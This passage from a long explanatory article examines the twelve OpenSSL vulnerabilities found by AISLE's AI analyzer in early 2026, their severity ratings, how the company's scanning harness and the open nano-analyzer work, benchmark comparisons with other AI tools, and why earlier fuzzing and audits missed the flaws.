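Vieiro, a Red Hat engineer, labels the same flaw "arbitrary code execution" in the title of *Fix CVE-2025-69419*, a patch for an older version of OpenSSL, but doesn't demonstrate it. The label seems to reflect the usual worst-case assumption about any write outside a buffer, and Mráz's account of what an attacker controls is better evidence.

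CVE-2025-68160 can overflow a buffer by more than one byte, but few programs use the affected code. OpenSSL handles input and output through objects called BIOs, which a programmer can connect in a chain so that each passes its data to the next. One of them, the line-buffering filter, collects output in a heap buffer until it reaches the end of a line, then passes the line on. The next BIO may accept only part of the data, for instance because it writes to a nearly full pipe. If this happened while a program was writing a lot of data without line breaks, the filter could write past the end of its buffer.

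OpenSSL doesn't use this filter by default for TLS connections, and its own command-line tools typically use it only on the VMS operating system. Other programs are exposed if they add the filter themselves, follow it with a BIO that can accept partial writes, and use it to write long text that an attacker can influence. Mráz says the flaw is rated Low because an attacker is unlikely to control these circumstances. BoringSSL's developers deleted the filter along with the rest of the VMS support when they first copied OpenSSL.

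### Signatures and encryption that stop short

CVE-2025-15469 and CVE-2025-69418 caused OpenSSL to report success while leaving part of the data unprotected, so there was no crash to alert anyone to the problem.

CVE-2025-15469 is in `openssl dgst`, a command for signing files and verifying signatures. Many signature algorithms work on a hash, which the command can calculate piece by piece as it reads the file. Others, known as one-shot algorithms, need the whole file at once. They include Ed25519, Ed448 and ML-DSA, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. For these, the command loads the file into a buffer limited to 16 MB. According to the documentation, a larger file should have produced an error. Instead, the command signed only the first 16 MB and reported success.

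If someone signs a 20 MB file in this way, the signature covers only the first 16 MB. An attacker can then replace the last 4 MB, and the file will still pass verification if the recipient uses the same command, which also reads only the first 16 MB.

The attack works only if both the signer and the recipient use the faulty command. If the recipient's program instead passes the whole file to OpenSSL's library functions, verification fails even if nobody has altered the file. The flaw does not affect programs that sign and verify through the library, or people who use `dgst` with algorithms that hash the file piece by piece.

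AISLE describes this as a flaw affecting post-quantum signatures and names only ML-DSA. That description is slightly too narrow, because the flaw also affects Ed25519 and Ed448, which are not post-quantum algorithms.

Mráz gives no explicit reason for rating the flaw Low, but a likely reason is that OpenSSL's Security Policy lists flaws that affect only the command-line tool as an example of Low severity. The project had applied this rule to CVE-2025-4575, an earlier flaw in another command, which OpenSSL traces to a copy-and-paste error. When a user told that command to mark a certificate as rejected for a certain use, it marked the certificate as trusted for that use instead. The rule seems rather generous in both cases, because people run these commands to establish trust. A company that distributed large software packages signed and checked with `dgst` would have had a serious problem.

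CIRCL's *CVE-2025-15469 (GCVE-0-2025-15469)* (2026) shows that CISA also assessed this flaw as mild, with no known exploitation, an attack that can't be automated and a partial technical impact.

CVE-2025-69418 concerns OCB, a form of authenticated encryption that works on 16-byte blocks and treats any shorter remainder separately. On processors with special encryption instructions, OpenSSL uses a fast routine for the full blocks and then ordinary code for the remainder. After the fast routine finished, OpenSSL left its position at the start of the message instead of moving it forward to the first unprocessed byte.

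In a 20-byte message, the fast routine encrypts the first 16 bytes, which form one full block. The code for the remaining 4 bytes then starts from the beginning of the message and processes bytes 1 to 4 again instead of bytes 17 to 20. If the program encrypts the message in place, bytes 17 to 20 stay readable. The authentication tag doesn't cover them either, so someone can change them in transit without being detected. The same happens to the last 1 to 15 bytes of any message whose length is not a multiple of 16 bytes, while a 32-byte message, for example, is fully protected.

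A program is exposed only if it calls the low-level functions CRYPTO_ocb128_encrypt() or CRYPTO_ocb128_decrypt() directly and passes them the full blocks and the remainder in a single call. Programs normally use OpenSSL's general encryption interface, EVP, which passes the full blocks and the remainder in separate calls, so each call starts in the right place. TLS doesn't use OCB. Mráz rated the flaw Low for these reasons.

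The harm to an exposed program would have been worse than a crash. Four bytes can hold a PIN or the end of a password. A programmer who looked at the encrypted message would see mostly unreadable data and have little reason to suspect the last few bytes. The Low rating depends entirely on how rarely programs call these functions, and Mráz names no program that does.

### Memory exhaustion through compressed certificates

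A server's certificates can make up much of the data exchanged at the start of a TLS connection, so TLS 1.3 lets the sender compress them. The message with the compressed certificates gives their uncompressed length, so the recipient can reserve enough memory before unpacking them.

OpenSSL's max_cert_list setting limits the size of certificate messages. In CVE-2025-66199, OpenSSL reserved memory for compressed certificates without applying this limit. An attacker could send a small message with a huge stated length and make OpenSSL reserve up to about 22 MiB before the connection failed. One such connection does little harm, but a thousand at once would take more than 21 GiB, enough to bring down many servers.

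Most web servers were not at risk from their visitors, because a server receives certificates only if it asks its clients for them, as some company networks and payment systems do. Clients are exposed whenever they connect to a malicious server that uses compression, but a single client would usually only use an extra 22 MiB of memory briefly. OpenSSL must also have been built with at least one of the compression methods brotli, zlib and zstd, and the two sides must agree to use it. Administrators who couldn't update could set the option SSL_OP_NO_RX_CERTIFICATE_COMPRESSION to stop OpenSSL from receiving compressed certificates. Node.js builds OpenSSL without compression. BoringSSL has its own code for this feature, which checks the stated length correctly.

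The advisory again contains no explicit reason for the rating. Mráz does say that the flaw doesn't corrupt memory or disclose information, and he lists the conditions above. OpenSSL's definitions allow either Moderate or Low for a flaw that only causes denial of service. TLS 1.3 is very widely used, and servers that request client certificates are affected too, so the Low rating must be based on the number of unlikely conditions. For an organisation that runs such servers with compression on, Moderate would have been a fair rating.

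### How much a Low CVE counts

AISLE's headline figure was twelve out of twelve, but ten of those flaws were rated Low. Three of the ten are type confusions that repeat the same mistake in different places, and counting them once would reduce the ten to eight. OpenSSL, not AISLE, assigned the CVE numbers, and it did so inconsistently. It gave those three type confusions separate numbers but put the overflow and the type confusion in the PBMAC1 code under one.

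People had already debated how much such findings mattered in autumn 2025, after AISLE's first three OpenSSL vulnerabilities. In the online discussion *aisle discovered three new openssl vulnerabilities* (2025), one participant, who was not a security professional, thought that all three had little real-world severity and that two were in places where people would look less. Another, who writes as lc and whose company has its own scanner, had reported several similar memory errors to OpenSSL and wasn't sure that any had received a CVE. This suggested to lc that AISLE's result might be less impressive than it sounded, because others might be finding similar flaws without getting CVEs.

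Fort replied that OpenSSL, not AISLE, had issued the CVEs, and that OpenSSL issues them conservatively. Some of AISLE's reports had led to fixes without a CVE. He argued that a low rating mostly reflects narrow conditions and rarely used features. In its post on the January release, AISLE called even one accepted vulnerability in OpenSSL a rare achievement. In a later post, it put less weight on the number of CVEs than on having its own fixes shipped for half of its OpenSSL findings.

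There is good evidence that OpenSSL turns down many candidates. lc's experience suggests this, whatever lc concluded from it. In September 2025 a user of OpenSSL's mailing list wrote that a colleague had spotted a security fix in the public code before the official release. Mráz answered that it was most likely a fix for something the project had not classed as a security issue. The yearly totals are also small. From OpenSSL's own list, Fort counted 15 CVEs with 2022 numbers, 18 with 2023 numbers and 9 with 2024 numbers, which is fewer than the ten Low flaws disclosed on one day in January 2026.

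But OpenSSL gives CVE numbers even to flaws that pose little danger. On 13 March 2026, it published CVE-2026-2673, a Low flaw that one of its own developers had found. Under certain settings, a server could agree on an older method of key exchange even though both sides supported a preferred one that resists quantum computers. Mráz, OpenSSL's chief technology officer, described the advisory that day as "in practice mostly informational". When NVD gave the flaw a score that scanners class as high, he called the flaw a "basically non-issue" and the score "hilarious". To get a CVE number, a reporter has to show a real mistake in released code that falls within the project's threat model, even if it matters to few people.

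The ten January flaws fit this description. Node.js depends on OpenSSL for its encrypted connections, and only two of the ten affected it, both through files that developers normally create themselves. None of the ten affects BoringSSL, but this is weaker evidence of their severity, because in most cases BoringSSL's developers had deleted the faulty code years earlier or OpenSSL had added it after the two libraries separated.

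AISLE's argument is stronger as a claim about skill than about safety. A flaw's severity depends on how many programs call the faulty function and with whose data, not on how hard the mistake is to see. Finding the OCB flaw requires following a position in memory from one piece of code to another and noticing that it never moves. That would have been just as hard if every browser used OCB, and OpenSSL would then presumably have rated the flaw High or Critical. But people read rarely used code less often, so the mistakes left in it may be easier to find than those in the code that handles every TLS connection. The CVE count doesn't show which effect is larger. It does show that the maintainers checked at least ten of the AI system's reports, besides the two more serious ones, and accepted them as genuine vulnerabilities.

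A CVE rated Low also creates work for people who were never at risk. Dimitri Ledkov, who publishes patched versions of OpenSSL, complained to Mráz in March that scanners flag every CVE regardless of OpenSSL's rating. Companies then have to install a fix or explain why they don't need one, which Ledkov thought could take thousands of engineering hours. The problem was worse for CVE-2026-2673 because OpenSSL announced it before any release contained the fix. Ledkov asked for a small release with every CVE, but Mráz refused, saying it would confuse users.

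The maintainers have since moved further from Ledkov's position. In July 2026, OpenSSL's policy still said that Low flaws would generally be handled in private until the next release, like Moderate ones. By October, the project had switched to developing fixes for Low flaws in public, announcing them in a weekly summary and including them in the next scheduled release. It advises users to plan updates for both Low and Moderate flaws "without undue haste".

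## How AISLE's system finds, checks and fixes flaws

AISLE has not published a technical description of its analyzer. Outsiders know about it from staff blog posts and interviews, and from nano-analyzer, a much simpler scanner that AISLE released in April 2026. This is common in the field. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), a paper on finding vulnerabilities with AI agents, says that few people have publicly presented a complete working method.

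The founders set out to speed up the repair of flaws that companies already knew about, Jaya Baloo told Bressers (2026) in *Finding difficult vulnerabilities with Jaya Baloo from AISLE*. Baloo objected to Fort's idea of a new scanner because security chiefs already had more known flaws than they could fix.

### From source code to patch

The analyzer is a program built around large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A model on its own can answer questions about code, but it can't reliably open files, run programs or remember earlier work. The surrounding program, usually called a harness or scaffold, connects the model to tools for these tasks, as Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* explains. The harness also controls which code the model receives and what happens to its answers.

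Fort divides the process into six stages. AISLE has not specified every input and output, so some entries in the table are inferred from what the stage has to do.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What AISLE has not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | A project's source code, or a proposed change to it | Code that deserves a closer look | How the system chooses, and how much it skips |
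| Analysis | The chosen code and facts about its surroundings | Suspected flaws with explanations | Models, prompts and number of attempts |
| Triage | Suspected flaws | A shorter list | How many false alarms remain, and how many real flaws are lost |
| Demonstration, if needed and possible | A flaw that survived triage | A test that triggers it | Which of the twelve OpenSSL flaws had one |
| Patch generation | The flaw and the code around it | A proposed fix | How many proposed fixes people discarded |
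| Patch verification | The repaired code | A verdict on the fix | Which tests the system runs |

The system can scan a whole existing codebase, and AISLE also offers an app that reviews pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). For one OpenSSL pull request that added a new cipher, it listed six possible problems, including a write outside a buffer, according to Fort in *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works*.

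A large project has too much code for a model to read in a single prompt, so a person or a program must choose which parts it reads. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, says that AISLE's system does this through targeting and repeated prompting, but gives no criteria for the choice. Press coverage is even less specific. TechRadar mentions "context-aware detection", priority scores for possible threats and fewer false positives, but gives no figures.

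The most important missing figure is the false-positive rate, the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be real. A system that lists 15 candidates to find twelve real flaws is a very different tool from one that lists 1,500. OpenSSL published the flaws it accepted, but neither it nor AISLE has published how many candidates the system produced or how many reports AISLE sent.

The most convincing way to check a suspected flaw is to trigger it in a running program. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* reports that running the software to confirm a suspicion, together with narrowing what is analysed, can cut false positives significantly. Fort calls this stage exploit construction, but he says in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, a post from June 2026, that AISLE doesn't chain flaws into working attacks. For one memory overflow in the FreeBSD operating system, AISLE supplied a limited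 test that triggered the flaw under AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects invalid memory access while a program runs.

OpenSSL credits AISLE's researchers with five of the fixes. AISLE says that its AI system proposed those patches and that people at both AISLE and OpenSSL reviewed them. The five do not include fixes for the two stack overflows, which were the most serious flaws, so the public record supports AISLE's claims about finding those two but not about fixing them.

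### What people do

According to Fort, people choose the targets, oversee the system and improve it, but do not find the flaws themselves. For important projects they also review the reports and patches by hand, though Fort says this rarely changes anything.

Other posts by the company show a little more of this steering. AISLE says that when the system flagged a problem in the code that lets curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, work with the wolfSSH library, staff noticed and "trained it on wolfSSH". This could mean extra training but more likely means that they aimed the system at that library. It led to two more CVEs. Fort's *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* credits three FreeBSD flaws to a researcher, Joshua Rogers, "using AISLE's AI system".

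AISLE calls the analyzer "autonomous". That seems fair for the search inside a given piece of code, if Fort's account is right. It's less fair for a whole project, because much of what human bug hunters do is return to the place where a first mistake turned up, and in the wolfSSH case people did that. AISLE has released no logs showing how often people did the same in the OpenSSL work.

### The system of autumn 2025

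The system has changed since it found the twelve flaws. Fort says that the OpenSSL results reflect its state in roughly mid-autumn 2025. That date is approximate, since AISLE did not report the High flaw until December. AISLE used no formal methods at the time, which are techniques for proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, but it has since added some. AISLE's 2026 posts about its methods and results therefore describe a later system and may not apply to the one that found the twelve flaws.

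Some websites say that a specific model found the flaws. Intelligibberish's *AI Finds 12 Zero-Days in OpenSSL That Humans Missed for 25 Years* (2026), for example, credits Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which is almost certainly wrong. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, about four weeks after AISLE sent the last of the twelve reports. That same week, Anthropic announced that the model had helped find more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software, and Fort wrote in response that AISLE's findings all predated the announcement. The error probably came from confusing the two sets of findings.

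An older Claude model may still have played some part. Fort says AISLE used a range of models, including Anthropic's, and got its best results with models not made by Anthropic. In Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), he describes the later mix as proprietary models plus open-source ones that AISLE fine-tuned, or trained further, on its own security knowledge. AISLE has never said which model found which OpenSSL flaw.

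### Nano-analyzer, the part outsiders can inspect

Nano-analyzer is a single Python file of about 1,700 lines, which AISLE published under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. Its prompts, its rules for discarding a finding and its output are all open to inspection. AISLE's *Nano-analyzer* describes three stages:

1. A model writes a briefing on one source file: what the file does, where untrusted data enters and how big the buffers are.
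2. The same model reads the file again with the briefing, looks for flaws function by function and lists what it finds, with a severity for each.
3. Every finding of medium severity or above goes through several rounds of sceptical review, five by default. The reviewing model can search the rest of the code for a check that would make the finding harmless. A final call to a model, the arbiter, reads all the rounds and rules the finding valid or invalid.

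Suppose the second stage reports that a function copies a message into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length. A reviewer can search for the function's callers. If every caller rejects messages over 64 bytes, the finding should fail. If the reviewers in four of five rounds and the arbiter still judge it valid, it survives with 80% confidence.

Unlike the commercial system, nano-analyzer does not choose targets, run the code, build a demonstration or write a patch. It reads every file, one at a time. AISLE warns users that the tool is biased towards memory errors in C and C++, produces false positives, and can miss whole classes of flaw, such as logic errors, cryptographic mistakes and anything that depends on several files. The OCB flaw in OpenSSL, which left the last bytes of a message unencrypted, is one such cryptographic mistake.

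In *System Over Model*, Fort tried nano-analyzer on the 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE had reported by January. It reliably found only a handful, and some of the others went undetected by every model he tested. Fort published figures for the vulnerability with the best results, the PKCS#12 overflow (CVE-2025-11187). GPT-5.4, the largest of six models, found it in all three runs, three open models each found it in two, and the two smaller versions of GPT-5.4 each found it in one. Since this was the best case, nano-analyzer can't explain how AISLE found the rest. It does show how such a system is generally structured and how well a cheap version works.

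On FreeBSD it did find new flaws. Fort ran it over the whole kernel, the core of the operating system, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. This took ten hours with GPT-5.4 nano, the cheapest model OpenAI then sold. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic triage. Fort sorted them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 more closely, by hand and with coding assistants. Several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one within days, and another was a memory error about 26 years old. The model calls for the whole weekend's work, including a scan of a second system, OpenBSD, cost less than $100, not counting people's time. Nobody checked the hundreds of findings further down the list.

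An outside test gives a better idea of how many false positives the tool produces. For clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, a researcher who teaches a course on such tools ran nano-analyzer on about 50 FreeBSD files, one of which contained a known vulnerability. With the open model Gemma 4 31B, triage marked 30 of 157 candidates as valid. The researcher checked all 30 against the source code and found one real defect, which wasn't the known vulnerability. With a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20b, triage kept 21 findings but dropped the known vulnerability because the triage rounds disagreed about it.

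Many of the misses were due to chance. When the researcher repeated the scan of the vulnerable file 17 times with Gemma, it flagged the flaw every time. GPT-OSS-20b kept the flaw during triage in 11 of 14 repeats. The false alarms, unlike the misses, required a change to the program.

### Does the system matter more than the model?

Fort's main argument in 2026 was that success in finding flaws depends more on the system around a model than on the model itself. He was responding to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and released only to selected organisations because of its ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities. AISLE has a commercial interest in this argument, because it sells a system and doesn't train frontier models.

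The first evidence came from small experiments on what Fort calls the jagged frontier, the way AI ability varies unevenly from task to task. Fort extracted the vulnerable functions behind two of Anthropic's showcase findings and gave them to eight smaller or cheaper models, with some context but no tools.

All eight models found the first flaw, a stack overflow in FreeBSD's network file system. One of them, GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each piece of text. The second flaw, in how OpenBSD handles network acknowledgements, is much harder to see because it depends on numbers growing so large that they wrap around and become negative. Fort graded the answers from A+ to F. GPT-OSS-120b's answer explained the whole flaw, while the answer from Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, described the code as robust.

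A third test used a short program that looks vulnerable but isn't. User input goes into a list, but a later line takes a different item out of the list, so the input never reaches the database. Fort tried more than 25 models and reported something close to inverse scaling, with small models doing better than large ones. His full results don't really support that, since OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all got it right and several of the smallest models got it wrong. "Jagged" does describe the results well, because GPT-OSS-20b passed this test and the larger GPT-OSS-120b failed it, the reverse of what happened with the OpenBSD flaw.

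Fort gave the models code already known to be faulty, sometimes with a hint such as "consider wraparound behavior". A system searching OpenSSL for flaws must first find the right function among thousands. Fort acknowledges this limitation and calls the results an upper bound on what the same models would do in a fully autonomous search.

A reader, Chase Brower, then gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated the test with more models. Six of them were run three times each on the repaired code, and 12 of the 18 runs reported an overflow that was no longer there. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. A program that answers "vulnerable" to everything would also have scored eight out of eight on the original test, so that result alone is very weak evidence that the models can detect flaws.

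Fort concluded that models need a system around them to remove such errors, and a week later he had some evidence for it. GPT-OSS-20b had wrongly reported the repaired flaw in all three earlier runs. It did so in none of three runs inside nano-analyzer, where it was given the whole 1,653-line file instead of one function. However, it found the real flaw in only two of three runs, down from three. The test was very small and counted only findings about that one flaw, so other false alarms in the same file didn't affect the result. Still, it's the fairest test of Fort's conclusion in AISLE's posts, because the model stayed the same and the system changed.

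Others got similar results. The researcher behind clearbluejar added one stage to nano-analyzer, in which the same model traces whether an attacker can reach the suspect code. This cut Gemma's findings from 30 to 5 and GPT-OSS-20b's from 21 to 4. In separate trials, the added stage kept the known vulnerability five times out of five. The experiments cost about $12 in total. m1-llie's *Revelio* describes another harness, which used two of Anthropic's cheaper models to scan nine projects for about $300 and found 19 vulnerabilities. In the subtitle, m1-llie claims only that the harness is as important as the model.

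The largest body of evidence, which comes from AISLE itself, fits that weaker version better. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten small or cheap models could rediscover 95 published CVEs that AISLE had found in eight projects, including OpenSSL. Each model ran inside a scanner based on nano-analyzer, four times per flaw, with and without the written briefing. Another model graded the results with the source of each answer hidden, and gave credit only if a finding named the same code, cause, attack condition and effect.

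The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 over its four runs. The weakest, Mistral Small 4, found 38 at best. So with the system held constant, the choice of model changed the result by 27 flaws. Changes to the system mostly did less:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Weakest model replaced by the best | From 38 to 65 of 95 flaws |
| Four runs instead of one | About 12 to 20 more flaws per model |
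| Briefing added | From 51.9% to 54.1%, averaged over all models |
| Three triage rounds and an arbiter instead of one round | From 974 to 1,007 successes, out of 1,900 |

Simecek and colleagues conclude that finding vulnerabilities is "a systems problem, not a single model call". Their figures support the idea that repeating runs helps. They also support mixing models, since one run each of four different models found slightly more flaws than four runs of the best one. But the figures can't settle whether the system matters more than the model, because every run used some version of the same simple scanner, and none used a model alone or a frontier model.

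The typical model found only 31% of the 45 flaws in projects written in C, as OpenSSL is, against 81% of those in JavaScript projects. Simecek and colleagues also made the task much easier by telling the scanner which files to examine. They did not check whether the findings that matched no CVE were real, so the study has no false-positive rate, though they report three or four distinct findings for each flaw found again. They all worked for or with AISLE. They disclose this, and released the data so that others can check it.

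*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* recounts that sceptics of Anthropic's announcement widely quoted the jagged-frontier post. In an exchange with that essay's author, Fort called the tests with tiny models "toy experiments" and asked readers to judge AISLE by the flaws it had found in real software.

### Public counts against Mythos

Fort wrote the June 2026 post "Mythos" at Home after a US government directive cut off Mythos for people who were not US nationals. He argued that AISLE matched Mythos at finding unknown flaws, but made no such claim about building attacks or general reasoning. As evidence, he counted public credits for CVEs. AISLE and Mythos had three each in FreeBSD, while AISLE had five to Mythos's one in OpenSSL's April release and at least five to one in curl.

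AISLE's posts are slightly inconsistent about how many FreeBSD flaws Anthropic found. The earlier post counts three in FreeBSD's April advisories alone. The June post also counts three, but that total includes the flaw Anthropic showcased, which FreeBSD had published in March. If both posts have the dates right, Anthropic found four.

A bigger problem is that such counts depend on how hard each side looked. Fort concedes that both companies may have findings that are not yet public, and that nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of OpenSSL it examined. Anthropic had said that Mythos found thousands of vulnerabilities, most of which could not have appeared in advisories by then. The three-to-three count in one project shows that AISLE's system finds things Anthropic's missed or never reported, but it is a poor estimate of which system would find more in the same code with the same effort.

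Fort also cites the Agentic Vulnerability Coverage Map, a ranking from the University of California, Berkeley, by Corban Villa, Darya Kaviani, Alice Cheriton and Raluca Ada Popa. Simecek and colleagues describe it as a daily census of CVEs attributed to AI agents. AISLE came first in three of its eight categories, and Anthropic and Google in one each. AISLE's three were the total number of vulnerabilities, the variety of types, and coverage of the types that the non-profit MITRE lists as most dangerous. The ranking is independent of AISLE and confirms that the company has found a large number of flaws of many kinds. But all three measures tend to rise with the amount of software a company scans, and a census of successes can't show what they cost or how many false reports came with them.

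### The curl comparison of August 2026

The comparison on curl was closer to a fair contest. On 24 August 2026 curl's creator, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that only three CVEs were pending for the next release. Mythos could find nothing more, and the list from Codex Security, OpenAI's tool for the same job, was empty. AISLE then ran its system. The next day Stenberg posted a score of 29 reports for AISLE and 0 for Mythos. Fort (2026) recounts in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that six became CVEs, all of Low severity, and that curl fixed them in version 8.22.0 on 2 September.

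This is better evidence than the June tallies because Stenberg had published the zeros before AISLE started, and because curl's maintainers, who had no stake in AISLE's success, decided what counted. Unlike in the experiments with isolated functions, nobody knew beforehand that the six flaws existed.

The zeros mean that the other tools found nothing further after earlier scans, whose results the maintainers had already dealt with. Stenberg described one such result in May, in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). AISLE was also searching code it had scanned before, and had announced six other CVEs in curl in June. Fort doesn't say how often anyone had run the other tools or with what settings. The number of runs matters because most of the successes in *HoF-Bench* came in only some of four identical runs.

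AISLE's success rate can't be worked out by dividing its six successful reports by the 29 that Stenberg counted. The maintainers had not finished their review when he posted that number, and a report that gets no CVE may still describe an ordinary bug. Fort also dates three of the six to 26 and 27 August, after Stenberg's count, so they may not be among the 29. In the interview that Bressers published on 7 September, Baloo thought that the number of CVEs had reached eight, with more reports still waiting for analysis. Fort doesn't say how many of the reports were wrong or what the run cost AISLE.

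He also does not name the models. Mythos and Codex Security work inside harnesses too, so the contest was between whole products. If AISLE used a frontier model for part of the work, its win would show that it had a better system around comparable models. If it used only small open models, the win would support Fort's thesis much more strongly.

The six flaws show how far the commercial system has moved beyond nano-analyzer. Only one is a memory error, in which the program uses memory it has already released. The other five are logic errors in the handling of certificates, connections and cookies, a type of error that AISLE warns nano-analyzer can miss entirely. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, replied to Stenberg that he was seeing the same pattern in Linux, and added, "No idea what Aisle is doing differently, but wow".

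## Why audits and fuzzing had missed the flaws

Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quotes Fort as saying that the library had already undergone millions of CPU-hours of fuzzing and over two decades of audits, some of them by Google. These totals don't show which parts of the library were tested or which kinds of mistake the tests could have detected. The age of each flaw also matters, because it is much less surprising that earlier checks missed a mistake from 2025 than one from 1999.

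### How old the flaws are

Fort says that three of the twelve flaws date from 1998 to 2000, and that one of them, CVE-2026-22796, came from SSLeay, Eric Young's library from which OpenSSL developed. Mráz's list of affected versions in the advisory fits the first claim. Any flaw in the code since 2000 must also be in version 1.0.2, released in 2015, and only three of the twelve affect that version.

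| Oldest affected branch | First release | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0.2 | 2015 | CVE-2025-68160 (line-buffering filter), CVE-2025-69421 (PKCS#12 decryption), CVE-2026-22796 (PKCS#7 signatures) |
| 1.1.1 | 2018 | CVE-2025-69418 (OCB), CVE-2025-69419 (PKCS#12 names), CVE-2025-69420 (timestamps), CVE-2026-22795 (PKCS#12 reading) |
| 3.0 | 2021 | CVE-2025-15467 (CMS) |
| 3.2 | 2023 | CVE-2025-15468 (QUIC) |
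| 3.3 | 2024 | CVE-2025-66199 (certificate compression) |
| 3.4 | 2024 | CVE-2025-11187 (PBMAC1) |
| 3.5 | 2025 | CVE-2025-15469 (`dgst` command) |

Each mistake entered the code by the year given, and some entered earlier. The maintainers did not analyse OpenSSL 3.2, so the compression flaw may have started there.

The source history shows that CVE-2026-22796 was more than 26 years old when Luigino Camastra of AISLE reported it, but doesn't quite confirm that the flaw came from SSLeay. On 11 May 1999, Stephen Henson shortened the function that contains the flaw (OpenSSL, 1999). Both the old and new versions use the signer's hash without checking its type. The file itself came from SSLeay. Ralf Engelschall imported it on 21 December 1998 (Engelschall, 1998, *Import of old SSLeay release*), and Young's copyright notice in *pk7_doit.c* covers 1995 to 1998. But OpenSSL's log of the file also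 shows that on 5 March 1999 Henson repaired signature checks that could fail if a message listed its attributes in a different order. He may have written the faulty function then.

The evidence for the other two old flaws is mostly by elimination, since no other flaw is old enough. But Henson's May 1999 list of current work includes cleaning up the PKCS#12 code, so OpenSSL had such code by then.

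The High flaw is much younger. It arrived with version 3.0 in September 2021, a little over four years before Fort reported it, and versions 1.0.2 and 1.1.1 do not have it. One online summary of AISLE's post dates the flaw's code to 1998 instead, probably because AISLE mentions "issues dating back to 1998" without naming them. The Moderate flaw had been in released versions for less than eleven months when AISLE found it, and the `dgst` flaw for about eight.

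Only three of the twelve flaws, all rated Low, can fairly be described as "missed for 25 years". Five others, including the two most serious, exist only in 3.x versions. For those five, the question is how simple mistakes got into new code at a project that had reformed its testing after Heartbleed. AISLE's earlier OpenSSL findings also included both old and recent flaws. According to AISLE, the three published in September 2025 had gone undetected for between about a year and more than 15 years.

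### What a fuzzer needs

A library runs only when another program calls it, so a fuzzer can't test OpenSSL directly. Someone first has to write a small test program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to one of the library's functions. The fuzzer then changes sample inputs at random and runs the test program on the results, often thousands of times a second.

Random changes alone would rarely get an input past the first check in a complicated format. Modern fuzzers therefore record which code each input reaches. If a changed input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further, working deeper into the program. The fuzzer also needs a sign that something has gone wrong, such as a crash, a warning from a tool like AddressSanitizer, or a run that takes too much time or memory.

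Clive Robinson, a reader of Schneier's blog, pointed out that random testing can turn up kinds of flaws that nobody has thought of, because a fuzzer doesn't need a description of a flaw to find it. But more computing time won't help much if the test program, the right starting inputs or a detectable sign of failure is missing.

The `dgst` command signed only the first 16 MB of a larger file and reported success. A fuzzer would have treated this as a normal run. A simple test that signed a large file and then verified it would also have passed, because the command made the same mistake when verifying. Paul Kehrer, who co-maintains a widely used Python encryption library, made the general point on the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that broken encryption can look to a developer just like encryption that works.

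The OCB flaw, which left the end of some messages unencrypted, didn't cause a crash either. The usual way to catch such errors is a known-answer test, which compares the library's output with a result known to be correct. Such a test would have exposed the flaw only if it gave the low-level function a message of, say, 20 bytes in one call, on a processor with special encryption instructions. Tests that use OpenSSL's general encryption interface would have passed despite the flaw.

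The certificate compression flaw caused an extra 22 MiB of memory use, but fuzzers commonly don't report memory use as a problem until it reaches hundreds of megabytes or more.

Fuzzing missed some of the flaws because no test program ran the functions that contain them. Seven of the twelve flaws are in code for file and message formats, and in most of these cases reading the input isn't enough to trigger the flaw. The CMS overflow happens when a program tries to decrypt a message, but OpenSSL's own fuzzing program for CMS only read each message and wrote it out again, so it could never reach the flaw. Similarly, a program has to verify a timestamp or a PKCS#7 signature, or unpack the encrypted part of a PKCS#12 file, before it runs the code with those flaws. Triggering the flaw with PKCS#12 names requires a call to one particular function, and triggering the QUIC crash requires a test server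 that looks up the ciphers a client offers.

Google's OSS-Fuzz-Gen project had already shown that new test programs can find flaws that existing ones miss. It uses a language model to write test programs for functions that existing ones don't reach, and to repair them if they fail to compile. In 2024, more than a year before the January release, one of these programs found CVE-2024-9143, a flaw in how OpenSSL handles an unusual type of elliptic curve, which could make a program read or write outside its memory. Google's engineers thought that the flaw had probably been there for two decades and that fuzzing with the existing, human-written test programs could not have found it. The AI wrote only the test program that called the flawed code, and the fuzzing itself was conventional.

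**Random changes seldom produce the necessary inputs.** To lengthen the initialization vector (IV) in a CMS message by 28 bytes, a fuzzer usually has to insert the bytes and raise the stated length of every ASN.1 element around the IV by the right amount. If one length is wrong, OpenSSL normally rejects the message before the overflow can occur. Fuzzers can keep the lengths consistent if someone builds or configures them to handle ASN.1.

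The type confusion in PKCS#7 signatures is hard for fuzzers to find for a different reason. Changing only the byte that gives the type of the signer's hash often turns the hash into another kind of string, which OpenSSL stores in the same way and can read without crashing. Changing the type to a Boolean doesn't work by itself, because a Boolean must be exactly one byte long. The fuzzer needs to change the type, length and content together.

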